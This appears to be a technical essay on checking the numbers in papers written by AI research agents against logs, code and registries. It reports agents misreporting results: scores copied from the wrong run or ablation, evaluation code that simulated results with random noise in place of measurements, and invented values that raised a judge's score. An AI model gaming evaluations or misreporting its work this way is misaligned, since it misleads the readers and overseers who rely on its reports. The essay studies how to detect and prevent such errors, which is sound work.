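A paper can satisfy a judge even when a checker certifies few of its numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker could process eight of the papers written by the agent Claude Opus 5.5. The official judge passed an average of 93% of the integrity criteria for these papers, but the checker certified only 14% of their numerical claims, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 76% for GPT-6-Astra.

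One likely reason is that the judge's few questions about tracing numbers mostly concerned headline results, and the agent met 86% of those criteria. The judge had probably never examined most of the numbers that the checker failed to certify.

The other 86% weren't necessarily wrong, since nearly all of the agent's values appeared somewhere in its files and the checker misses many correct claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that the checker misses correct claims at similar rates for different agents, because it certified 50% of the traceable claims in their sample for GPT-5.6-Sol and 49% for all other agents together. That comparison is weak, because they chose the sample so that about 40% of it was certified claims, which could make the rates look similar even if they weren't.

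The checker's recall seems to differ between agents. If it certified 76% of GPT-6-Astra's claims and about 90% of those certifications were right, it found at least two thirds of that agent's traceable claims, about twice its average recall. Some of the gap between the agents may therefore come from how they write and label their results. Checking a random sample of Claude Opus 5.5's claims by hand would show how much of the gap comes from numbers that can't be traced.

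## What do a match and a missing match show?

Even a match with the right log entry doesn't prove that the experiment was sound. A missing match proves less, because correct numbers often have no matching entry.

### When the checker finds nothing

In the held-out papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, the strict version of their checker left 31 real claims unconfirmed, and annotators traced 19 of them. Weighted to represent whole papers, the traced share was 57%, compared with 72% in the development sample. At the held-out rates, the checker would confirm about 23 of every 100 results and leave 77 unconfirmed. A reader who called those 77 false would be wrong about 44 of them.

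For many of these claims, the right entry existed but the checker failed to link it. Others had no entry, often for innocent reasons. The annotators put six claims in this group. Some quoted earlier literature, some appeared to be values calculated during writing and never saved, and some had no candidate source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the files alone don't show that any of the six was fabricated.

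Files can also go missing when authors submit their work. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI, published code audits by an AI agent, as its *Paper Submissions* page explains. The *Code Audit Report* on submission 197 describes a folder called "Raw experiment data" that held only web pages listing the result files. The auditor couldn't trace the paper's scores, but it also found no hard-coded accuracies or other metrics in the code.

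All the results for submission 284 were on an external website. In Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on the submission, the auditor judged that the code was probably real but rated the risk as high, partly because the code used GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, which the auditor wrote didn't exist. All four were publicly available by the date of the audit. A language model's training data ends months before people use the model, so it can mistake anything newer for an invention. FabScore, from Chen and colleagues, also counts a claimed model or dataset that has never existed as fabrication, so its agent needs to look up names before applying that rule.

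"Not traced" is a fair verdict in all these cases because, unlike "fabricated", it describes the result of the search rather than what the authors did.

### What unsupported numbers turn out to be

Apart from those six, the other 47 unsupported claims in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' sample had the wrong source. After weighting, such claims make up 81% of the unsupported ones. These are the recurring patterns:

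| Pattern | In the paper | In the files |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation for a mean | average error of 0.045 | 0.0453, a standard deviation from another run |
| Baseline for the new method | fidelity of 0.9992 | 0.99920, from the baseline's run |
| One seed for an average | mean error over three seeds | one seed's error |
| Wrong condition | error of 0.144 with raw input | 0.1437, with a learned encoder |
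| Unrelated log line | overhead multiplier of 1.57 | a step that took 1.57 seconds |
| Setting for a result | encoder result of 0.1000 | a configuration value |

The first four look like copying mistakes, which the authors could correct from their own files. The 1.57 probably isn't one, because nobody would look for an overhead multiplier in a timing line. That number may have no source and match the line by chance, but it still counts as "wrong source".

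The decoy results allow a rough estimate of how often this happened. Of the 53 unsupported values, 5 had no match outside bulk data, compared with 28% of the deliberately wrong values. If numbers without a source match at the same rate as the deliberately wrong values, the sample contained about 5/0.28, or 18, of them. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on only five claims, but it suggests that misattribution is less dominant than 47 to 6 implies, though still the more common error.

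A low share of untraced claims in a paper also doesn't show that its numbers are correct, because most wrong numbers would match some logged output. The average share for each of the nine agents in the benchmark was between 0.8% and 6.6%.

### When the log contradicts the paper

Sometimes the right source is easy to identify but contains a different value from the manuscript. This accounts for most of what FabScore calls "result fabrication". Of 206 such claims, 85.9% conflicted with stored logs or other saved results, so a checker could find most of these errors without rerunning anything. Another 10.2% conflicted with a new run, and 2.9% were mathematically impossible. In one paper, a table reported a difference of about 10 percentage points where the results file had 2.2.

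The percentages are approximate, because a language model sorted the claims into causes. A conflict with the log can also distract from a bigger problem. When people reviewed FabScore's findings in 30 papers, they moved 18 claims from "result fabrication" to "experiment fabrication". The agent had detected the mismatched numbers but missed that the code didn't carry out the described experiment.

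Even when a reported number clearly contradicts the logged one, the cause can remain unknown. Agents4Science's *Detailed Code Audit Report* on submission 291 compares the paper's headline score of 97.5% with the 89.5% in its results file. The other three methods' scores were also 7 to 8 points higher in the paper. The auditor suggested that someone had inflated the results by hand, used different data or filtered the results afterwards.

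The paper's four scores all fit a count of 162 test cases, the number in the results file. Its 97.5% is 158 out of 162, and the other three scores are 135, 134 and 127 out of 162. Only 163 of the 1,001 one-decimal percentages from 0 to 100 are possible with 162 cases, so four arbitrary percentages would all fit less than once in a thousand times. The paper's margin of error, 2.4 points, also matches the standard formula for 158 out of 162. The scores therefore probably came from a real count of 162 cases, perhaps with a different scoring rule or an earlier version of the method. The submission contains no code, so nobody can tell which from it. The verdict should be "contradicted by the results file, cause unknown".

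### Errors in ScientistOne's audit

Meng and colleagues found a different mix of errors when they reran the programs behind papers by five research systems. They confirmed 22 errors, none of them in papers by their own system, ScientistOne:

| Error | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score differs from the rerun | 13 | 12.74 in the paper, 26.24 on rerunning |
| Score taken from another stage of the search | 4 | 25.39 in the paper, 22.79 for the submitted code |
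| Paper has no score to check | 2 | results section missing from the PDF |
| Paper and evaluator use different metrics | 2 | cost per transfer instead of a combined score |
| Program couldn't be rerun | 1 | runs many other experiments before giving a score |

All four scores from the wrong stage came from AI Scientist-v2, a system by Sakana AI. It works in four stages and chooses its final program from the first two. The last stage runs ablations, which are versions of the program with a part removed or changed to see how much that part matters. The language model that writes the paper receives summaries of all four stages.

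In one case the chosen program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39. Meng and colleagues traced that number to an ablation in a file called `ablation_summary.json`. A plain search would have matched the number to that file, so a checker also has to establish which version of the program produced the score. Meng and colleagues say the model picks the most favourable score. But in another of the four papers the reported score was 4.7% too low, which looks more like confusion.

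The paper whose program couldn't be rerun had a similar problem. It reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark whose scores range from 0 to 1. The system did calculate this number, but as an internal measure rather than a benchmark score. The paper also compared it with a baseline's 1,537,927.99, an improvement of about 0.005%.

Some of the 13 mismatches may not be reporting errors. Two of AI Scientist-v2's programs adjusted their own settings before producing a score, but skipped this step when Meng and colleagues reran them. One scored 26.26 with the adjustment and 22.34 without it. The paper's number was correct for the original run, and a comparison with the original log should have confirmed it.

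Selection, as well as misreporting, could explain the nine small gaps described earlier, which consistently favoured the paper. If a system tries many programs and keeps the one with the highest score, that score probably reflects some luck as well as merit, so it will tend to fall when someone runs the program again. A log checker would find the original score and could also count the attempts before it.

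### When the log itself is worthless

A match is most convincing when the checker can trace the number from the paper to the output file and then to the code that calculated it. Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for one submission describes such a case. The submission reports an F statistic of 78.68, which measures how strongly the averages of several groups differ. The code's output is 78.681736, and the auditor confirmed that standard statistical software had calculated it.

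Even here, the match doesn't show that the test was appropriate. One group had a mean of 4.000 and a standard deviation of 0.000, so all its scores were the same. The usual test assumes that scores vary by similar amounts in every group, so a statistician might object to the analysis even though the authors copied their numbers correctly.

A hard-coded result is more serious. Chen and colleagues found 1,174 "experiment fabrications", and in 44.6% of them the code had replaced part of the experiment with simulated or typed-in values. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% and defined it as the share of attempts that reached the goal within a step limit. The evaluation script instead added random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85 and never counted successful attempts.

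The scores from such a script vary between runs as real ones would. If the script saves them, a checker that reads only result files could certify both the mean and the standard deviation.

A checker can catch some of these cases by finding the line of code that calculates the logged value. A hard-coded constant or a call such as `np.random.normal` is a warning sign. Random numbers have many legitimate uses, such as shuffling data, and are a problem only if they replace a measurement.

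The test for impossible scores also helps here, and it works better on logs than on papers because rounding in papers hides digits the test needs. For example, a logged success rate of 0.8731946 can't come from 200 attempts.

Sometimes the code can't have produced the files either. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) covers submission 295, a search for new catalysts. The submission says 82% of the candidates met a stability limit of 0.05 electronvolts per atom. One function in the code estimates stability by drawing a random number between 0 and 0.2, which would put about 25% of candidates under the limit. Another draws from a different range, which would put about 50% under it.

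The submission also included CSV files with the data behind the figures, but the auditor found no code that could have generated them. A checker that indexed those files would confirm every value in the figures. The verdict should mention that the files' origin is unknown. They might come from code left out of the submission, or someone might have made them up.

The auditor also treated the long decimals in these files, such as 0.7229095437628683, as a sign of placeholder data. That is weak evidence, because Python normally prints that many digits. The results file in submission 291 contains 0.8950617283950617, which is 145 divided by 162.

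Some systems seem to write worthless logs far more often than others. FabScore reported fabrication in over half the claims by MLR-Agent, a system from 2025, but in 0.4% of those by FARS, from 2026. In the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, also from 2026, the official judge failed 52% of the criteria on whether the code matched the paper, but 1% of those on hard-coded values. The two methods aren't directly comparable, but both results suggest that faked measurements are much rarer in some newer systems.

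### Is "fabrication" the right word?

Chen and colleagues use "fabrication" for any discrepancy between the paper and the code, or between the reported results and those the code produces. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use the term only for a number that was never produced, and regard fabrication as a question of intent.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues count the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992 as misattribution, but FabScore's instructions classify a result taken from a different model or run as "result fabrication", and one example describes such a swap as deliberate. So a high fabrication rate from FabScore doesn't contradict Alfaqeeh and colleagues' finding that most unsupported numbers are real values in the wrong place.

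The broad definition has some merit, because a false number misleads readers whatever its cause and a checker can apply the definition without guessing at anyone's motives. But most researchers understand "fabrication" as an accusation of misconduct, and a mismatch alone doesn't justify one. Errors are common in papers written by people too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study in which statcheck found at least one inconsistent p-value in about half of the psychology papers examined, and they note that such errors are mostly inadvertent.

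Neutral wording could also make deliberate misreporting look harmless. If a paper has eight misattributed numbers and all eight favour the new method, carelessness is a poor explanation, because random mistakes should sometimes make the method look worse. A checker can report how many errors favour the method and leave the question of intent to people who can ask the authors.

Both groups agree that missing evidence isn't proof. FabScore's instructions require a visible contradiction for a fabrication verdict, so missing code or files alone are not enough.

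These verdicts would cover most cases without implying a motive:

| Verdict | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Supported | The value, run, metric, split and statistic all fit |
| Contradicted | The right source is known and gives a different value |
| Found elsewhere | The value occurs only for a different result |
| Ambiguous | Several sources or averaging rules fit |
| Not traced | The search found no source |

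"Found elsewhere" is weaker than "contradicted" because the match may be a coincidence and the right source may be missing.

### What to report about one claim

For each claim, FabScore records the text, a reason for the verdict and the relevant files or functions. If it ran any code, it also records the exact command. A log checker should also record the log entries it checked and the averaging rules it tried, so that an author can see where the search went wrong.

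Suppose the review team's abstract says that the new method averages 87.0% on the test split. The report could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | "On the test split, the new method averages 87.0%" (abstract) |
| Files searched | all result files for the new method's three seeds |
| Candidate entries | test accuracy for seed 3, 0.8703; mean validation accuracy, 0.870 |
| Conventions tried | mean 86.3, median 86.1, best seed 87.0 |
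| Origin of the values | evaluation script, which compares predictions with labels |
| Verdict | contradicted |
| Reason | the mean test accuracy is 86.3%; the 87.0 fits the best seed or the validation mean |

The author can now correct the number to 86.3, or change the sentence if it was meant to report the best seed. The report doesn't need to identify which of the two candidates the author copied.

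The list of searched files matters most when the verdict is "not traced". If the checker skipped a binary file or stopped at a time limit, the author may be able to supply the missing value in a minute.

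## Can numbers be tied to the log while the paper is written?

The methods described so far start with a finished paper and search for the source of each number. Authors can avoid most of that search by having a program copy the numbers from the result files into the paper. Nobody has to retype the numbers, and each one has a recorded source before the paper is published.

### Documents that run code

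Statisticians have worked this way for more than twenty years. In 2002 Friedrich Leisch introduced Sweave, a tool that lets authors put code in the statistical language R inside a LaTeX document. Sweave runs the code and replaces it with the resulting numbers, tables and figures. The review team could write:

```
The new method reaches \Sexpr{round(100 * mean(new_scores), 1)}\% accuracy.
```

With the three test scores in `new_scores`, this prints 86.3. If the team reruns the experiment and rebuilds the document, the number changes with the data. The author still has to control the formatting, because R prints a mean of exactly 86.0 as 86.

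Yihui Xie released a successor, knitr, about a decade later. It also runs other languages, such as Python, and can store and reuse the output of slow code. Reusing output can bring stale numbers back, because by default knitr reruns a piece of code when it has been edited, but not when a data file it reads has changed.

Running an analysis inside the document works well when it takes minutes. But training six models may take days on another machine, so machine learning teams usually run the experiments first and have the document read the saved results.

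### From a run record to a macro

Suppose the review team's script calculates the new method's mean and saves this record:

```
{"macro": "newacc", "value": 0.8634, "scale": 100, "decimals": 1,
 "runs": ["new/seed_1", "new/seed_2", "new/seed_3"],
 "split": "test", "metric": "accuracy", "combine": "mean",
 "code_version": "9c1e07b"}
```

A second script turns the record into a line of LaTeX in a file called `numbers.tex`, and the author uses the macro in the text:

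```
\newcommand{\newacc}{86.3}

The new method reaches \newacc\% accuracy on the test split.
```

The author can still type 87.0 by hand instead of using the macro. The build (the process that turns the source files into a PDF) therefore needs a check that fails when it finds a decimal with no matching record. Two papers from 2026 describe builds with this check.

Youssef (2026), in *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks*, studied how the way researchers join recordings of network traffic affects the scores of attack detectors. Each run writes a manifest along with its result. The manifest records the code version, the seed, the output paths, and hashes of the configuration, input data and software environment. A script generates the macros from these manifests, and the build fails if:

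- a number that looks like a measurement has no value in any manifest
- two runs give different values for the same macro
- the index of macros no longer agrees with the manifests
- a derived quantity disagrees with the values printed beside it

Settings and values quoted from other papers are exempt, so the author types them and labels them as such. The few other numbers that aren't measurements go on a short list of exceptions, each with a reason. Youssef also keeps a claim ledger, a file that links every sentence in the abstract and introduction to the run that supports it.

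*Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε* (Kyo, 2026), a paper about a small constant in the common training algorithm Adam, generates its macros from the ledger. A script reads each result from the saved files, and the result becomes a row in `claims.jsonl` with the script's name and hash. Another program generates `numbers.tex` from the rows. Its check rejects any macro without a matching row and any decimal typed directly into the main text. Language models drafted the text, so the check also keeps them from adding their own decimals.

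Kyo's macros print verdicts as well as numbers. Before the runs, Kyo defined a wrong prediction as one less than a quarter of the measured value or more than four times it. One prediction was 0.269 times the measured value, just inside the limit, so the macro prints "NOT-FIRING", the registered term for a prediction that doesn't count as wrong. The author still writes the sentence around the verdict but can't change the limit unnoticed.

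Neither paper measured how often a wrong number gets past its build. Kyo's rule, as described, applies to decimals, so a typed "400 epochs" would probably pass. Youssef describes a more serious failure. One check reported that every number in the manuscript came from a manifest, but it had read only the file it had generated from those manifests. An author can test for this by typing a false result into the manuscript and seeing whether the build fails.

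### AutoResearchClaw's registry

*AutoResearchClaw* describes a research system in which a language model writes the paper after the experiments have finished. To stop the model from inventing results, the system works in five steps:

1. The experiment code reports its scores through functions that it can't change. It has no network access while it runs, so it can't download ready-made results.
2. The system collects the scores in a registry, which holds the mean, standard deviation and individual seed values for each experimental condition. The writing model can read the registry but not edit it.
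3. A program fills LaTeX tables from the registry and gives them to the writing model.
4. When the draft is finished, a verifier extracts its numbers again and looks up each one among the values for the condition it describes.
5. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results section has no match, the system rejects the draft. In other sections it replaces the number with a visible placeholder.

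In the review team's paper, this would catch both an invented 91.7% and a baseline score reported for the new method.

The developers tested the system with and without the registry check. It wrote papers on ten topics, with three attempts at each, and they kept the best attempt. A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10 for quality. With the check, 3 of the 10 papers were accepted, and a manual audit found no fabricated values in the selected papers. Without it, 5 were accepted, but 3 of those 5 contained values that appeared in no measurement record. The sample is small, but it suggests that the check prevents fabricated values and that such values can make a paper look better to a judge.

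The registry also blocks papers when there are no results to report. In another experiment, 13 of 70 attempts gave no valid paper, and 11 of these stopped at the drafting stage, mostly because no usable measurements existed. Some experiments had missing software packages or datasets, and others were too large for the time limit. Stopping was correct, but the system didn't distinguish between these causes. The developers propose stating the cause in the draft's header and limitations section.

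### ScientistOne's evidence tags

Meng and colleagues' system, ScientistOne, records a source for each claim as it writes. A language model first writes an outline and tags every factual claim in it with its source, which may be a log line, a score file, a citation or an ablation result.

A program then checks that every file named in the tags exists and that the headline score matches the score of the best run. Another model call looks for contradictions, exaggerated claims and missing comparisons, and a third rewrites or removes whatever failed. The system repeats this at most twice. If too few claims have support, it stops without writing the paper.

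Next, the system turns the outline into LaTeX, one section at a time. Each sentence with an experimental number gets a tag such as `{source: "experimental_log.md:212"}`. The verifier looks for the number within three lines of line 212 and accepts values within 5%. The system rewrites or removes sentences that fail this check, then deletes the tags from the final paper.

The verifier passed 627 of the 639 claims it extracted (98.1%), and most of the 12 failures were the extraction errors described earlier. This pass rate isn't an independent measure of accuracy, because the same verifier helps produce the papers. The researchers inspected the 12 failures by hand but don't report a similar check of the 627 passes.

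The log can also be wrong, because the tags cite a Markdown file that the agent maintains while it develops its solution. If the agent entered a wrong score there, a claim citing that score would still pass. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker ignores Markdown notes for this reason. ScientistOne's headline scores are safer because the system compares them with the evaluator's output.

### Rerunning the programs

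The rerun by Meng and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is the closest thing to an outside test of AutoResearchClaw's numbers. Only 5 of its 12 headline scores held up, compared with all 12 for ScientistOne. The researchers give three causes:

| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| Missing modules | Five of the system's 15 programs needed helper files that weren't submitted with them, so they crashed and received a fallback score |
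| Different evaluator | For one task, the system's copy of the evaluator had a patch that the official version lacked, so the same program got two different scores |
| Noise | In a scheduling task, random choices without a fixed seed changed the scores by 2% to 3% |

None of these causes means that a paper misreported its registry. The registry is meant to ensure that a number came from the original run. Passing a rerun also requires complete submitted files, the same score from the official evaluator, and a stable result. AI-Researcher passed 9 of 12, although *AutoResearchClaw* describes it as not verifying results against measurements. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether registries prevent copying errors.

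The failures still matter because a score from a patched evaluator can't be compared fairly with scores from the official one, even if the paper copied it perfectly. A registry could prevent that confusion by storing the evaluator's version with each value. It could also list every file needed to run the program.

The researchers who ran this audit also had a conflict of interest, because they built the competing system. They had to adapt AutoResearchClaw to tasks it wasn't designed for. Its planner, for example, designed projects with several files before it received the benchmark's one-file limit. They gave it more than six times its default number of iterations and never reran it to improve a score, but they acknowledge that its developers might have got better results. A fairer test of the registry would compare every printed number with the saved output of the original run.

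### Right numbers in wrong sentences

The review team's build would accept this sentence:

```
The new method reaches \newacc\% accuracy on the validation split.
```

The macro's record is valid, but it is for the test split. A longer name, such as `\newTestAccMean`, would make the mistake easier to see. A claim ledger helps more, because a person or a language model can compare the sentence with the recorded method, split and metric. This is the same linking problem as before, but with one candidate record instead of thousands.

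The record also needs enough detail to tell similar results apart. Youssef found that the same ECOD outlier detection model scored 0.758 on 240,000 records processed alone and 0.755 on the same records processed with others. A macro that named only the method, dataset and metric could refer to either result.

Even a detailed ledger can't guarantee that a paper's interpretation of a number is correct. Earlier versions of Youssef's paper included some of the current version's measurements, but with an interpretation Youssef has since withdrawn. They also described a scoring rule that the released code didn't use.

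AI-written papers have the same problem. The rerun confirmed the headline score of one ScientistOne paper, but the paper described a search guided by a language model, and the submitted program was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. An AutoResearchClaw paper, whose score was within 3% of the rerun, described a method that used an approximation to avoid running the full simulator, but the code ran the full simulator at every step. Catching these errors requires comparing the text with the code, which Meng and colleagues did in a separate check.

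### Bad results in a good registry

A registry preserves whatever the experiment produced. In one case from *AutoResearchClaw*, the system compared eight ways of using cross-validation to choose a model. All eight showed exactly zero bias and zero variance, so the experiment couldn't show which was best. The system's checks flagged the identical results, but the run continued, and the zeros passed the number check because they were real logged values.

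The remedy is to check the experiment before writing begins. In another run on the same topic, the system received scripted expert guidance to make sure the procedures gave different results. It then produced nine sets of results that differed and a paper that passed its quality check. A similar check could stop the review team's build if the baseline and the new method had identical scores for every seed.

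### Derived quantities need a rule

AutoResearchClaw's registry has no obvious place for a difference between two conditions, so a strict lookup could reject a correct gain of 2.3 points. One solution is to give the gain its own record, as with the earlier record for the error reduction, and generate a macro from it.

The team also has to decide whether to calculate with exact or printed values. Youssef uses printed values so that readers can repeat the arithmetic. For example, printed scores of 0.755142 and 0.728337 give a difference of 0.026805. With six decimals, using printed values changes a result by less than 0.00001. With the review team's single decimal, the choice determines whether a result is 2.3 or 2.2 points. Either rule is defensible, but the build should apply the same one throughout the paper.

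### Claim-aware traces

Each of these systems has its own format, so a checker built for one can't read another's records. In August 2026, Yin and colleagues proposed the more general format described earlier. Agents record the link between each claim and its evidence while writing, and a separate checker adds the verdict.

Stored links would also help when a result changes. If the review team found a bug in the baseline's scoring code, it could list every sentence that depended on the affected runs, including those that report the gain and the error reduction.

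Yin and colleagues specified the checker but didn't build it, so there is no evidence yet of how many errors it would catch. The design also depends on agents recording the right links, since an agent could cite the wrong run in a record that otherwise looks in order.

### Which approach suits which paper

Generating the numbers works best for new papers whose authors control both the experiments and the build. It is especially useful when the team expects to rerun experiments or when a language model writes the text. The extra work is harder to justify for a short paper with three results, but even then a script that fills one table from the result files would prevent most copying errors.

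Tagging numbers during writing can't help with existing papers, which have no tags. Adding tags later is difficult, as He and colleagues found with existing research records. Referees and readers usually see only the PDF, which contains the printed numbers but not the macros behind them. For these papers, someone has to match the numbers to the logs afterwards.

The two approaches also cover different errors:

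| Problem | Generating the numbers | Matching afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped number | prevents it | can catch it if the right source is clear |
| Value calculated while writing and never saved | saves it with its formula | has to reconstruct it |
| Number placed in the wrong sentence | doesn't prevent it | can catch it from the context |
| File that the build check never read | misses it | can check it separately |
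| Paper without a ledger | can't be used | works if the logs survive |

Authors can make later matching much easier by publishing the ledger with the paper. A checker could then go straight to the named log entry, but it should still compare the entry with the raw logs, since the same people or agents produced both the ledger and the paper.

Publishing the records can be awkward when a paper is under anonymous review. Kyo removed names and paths from a copy of the project files, which changed the files' hashes. Of the 66 scripts with built-in tests, 13 then would not run because the files no longer matched the expected hashes.
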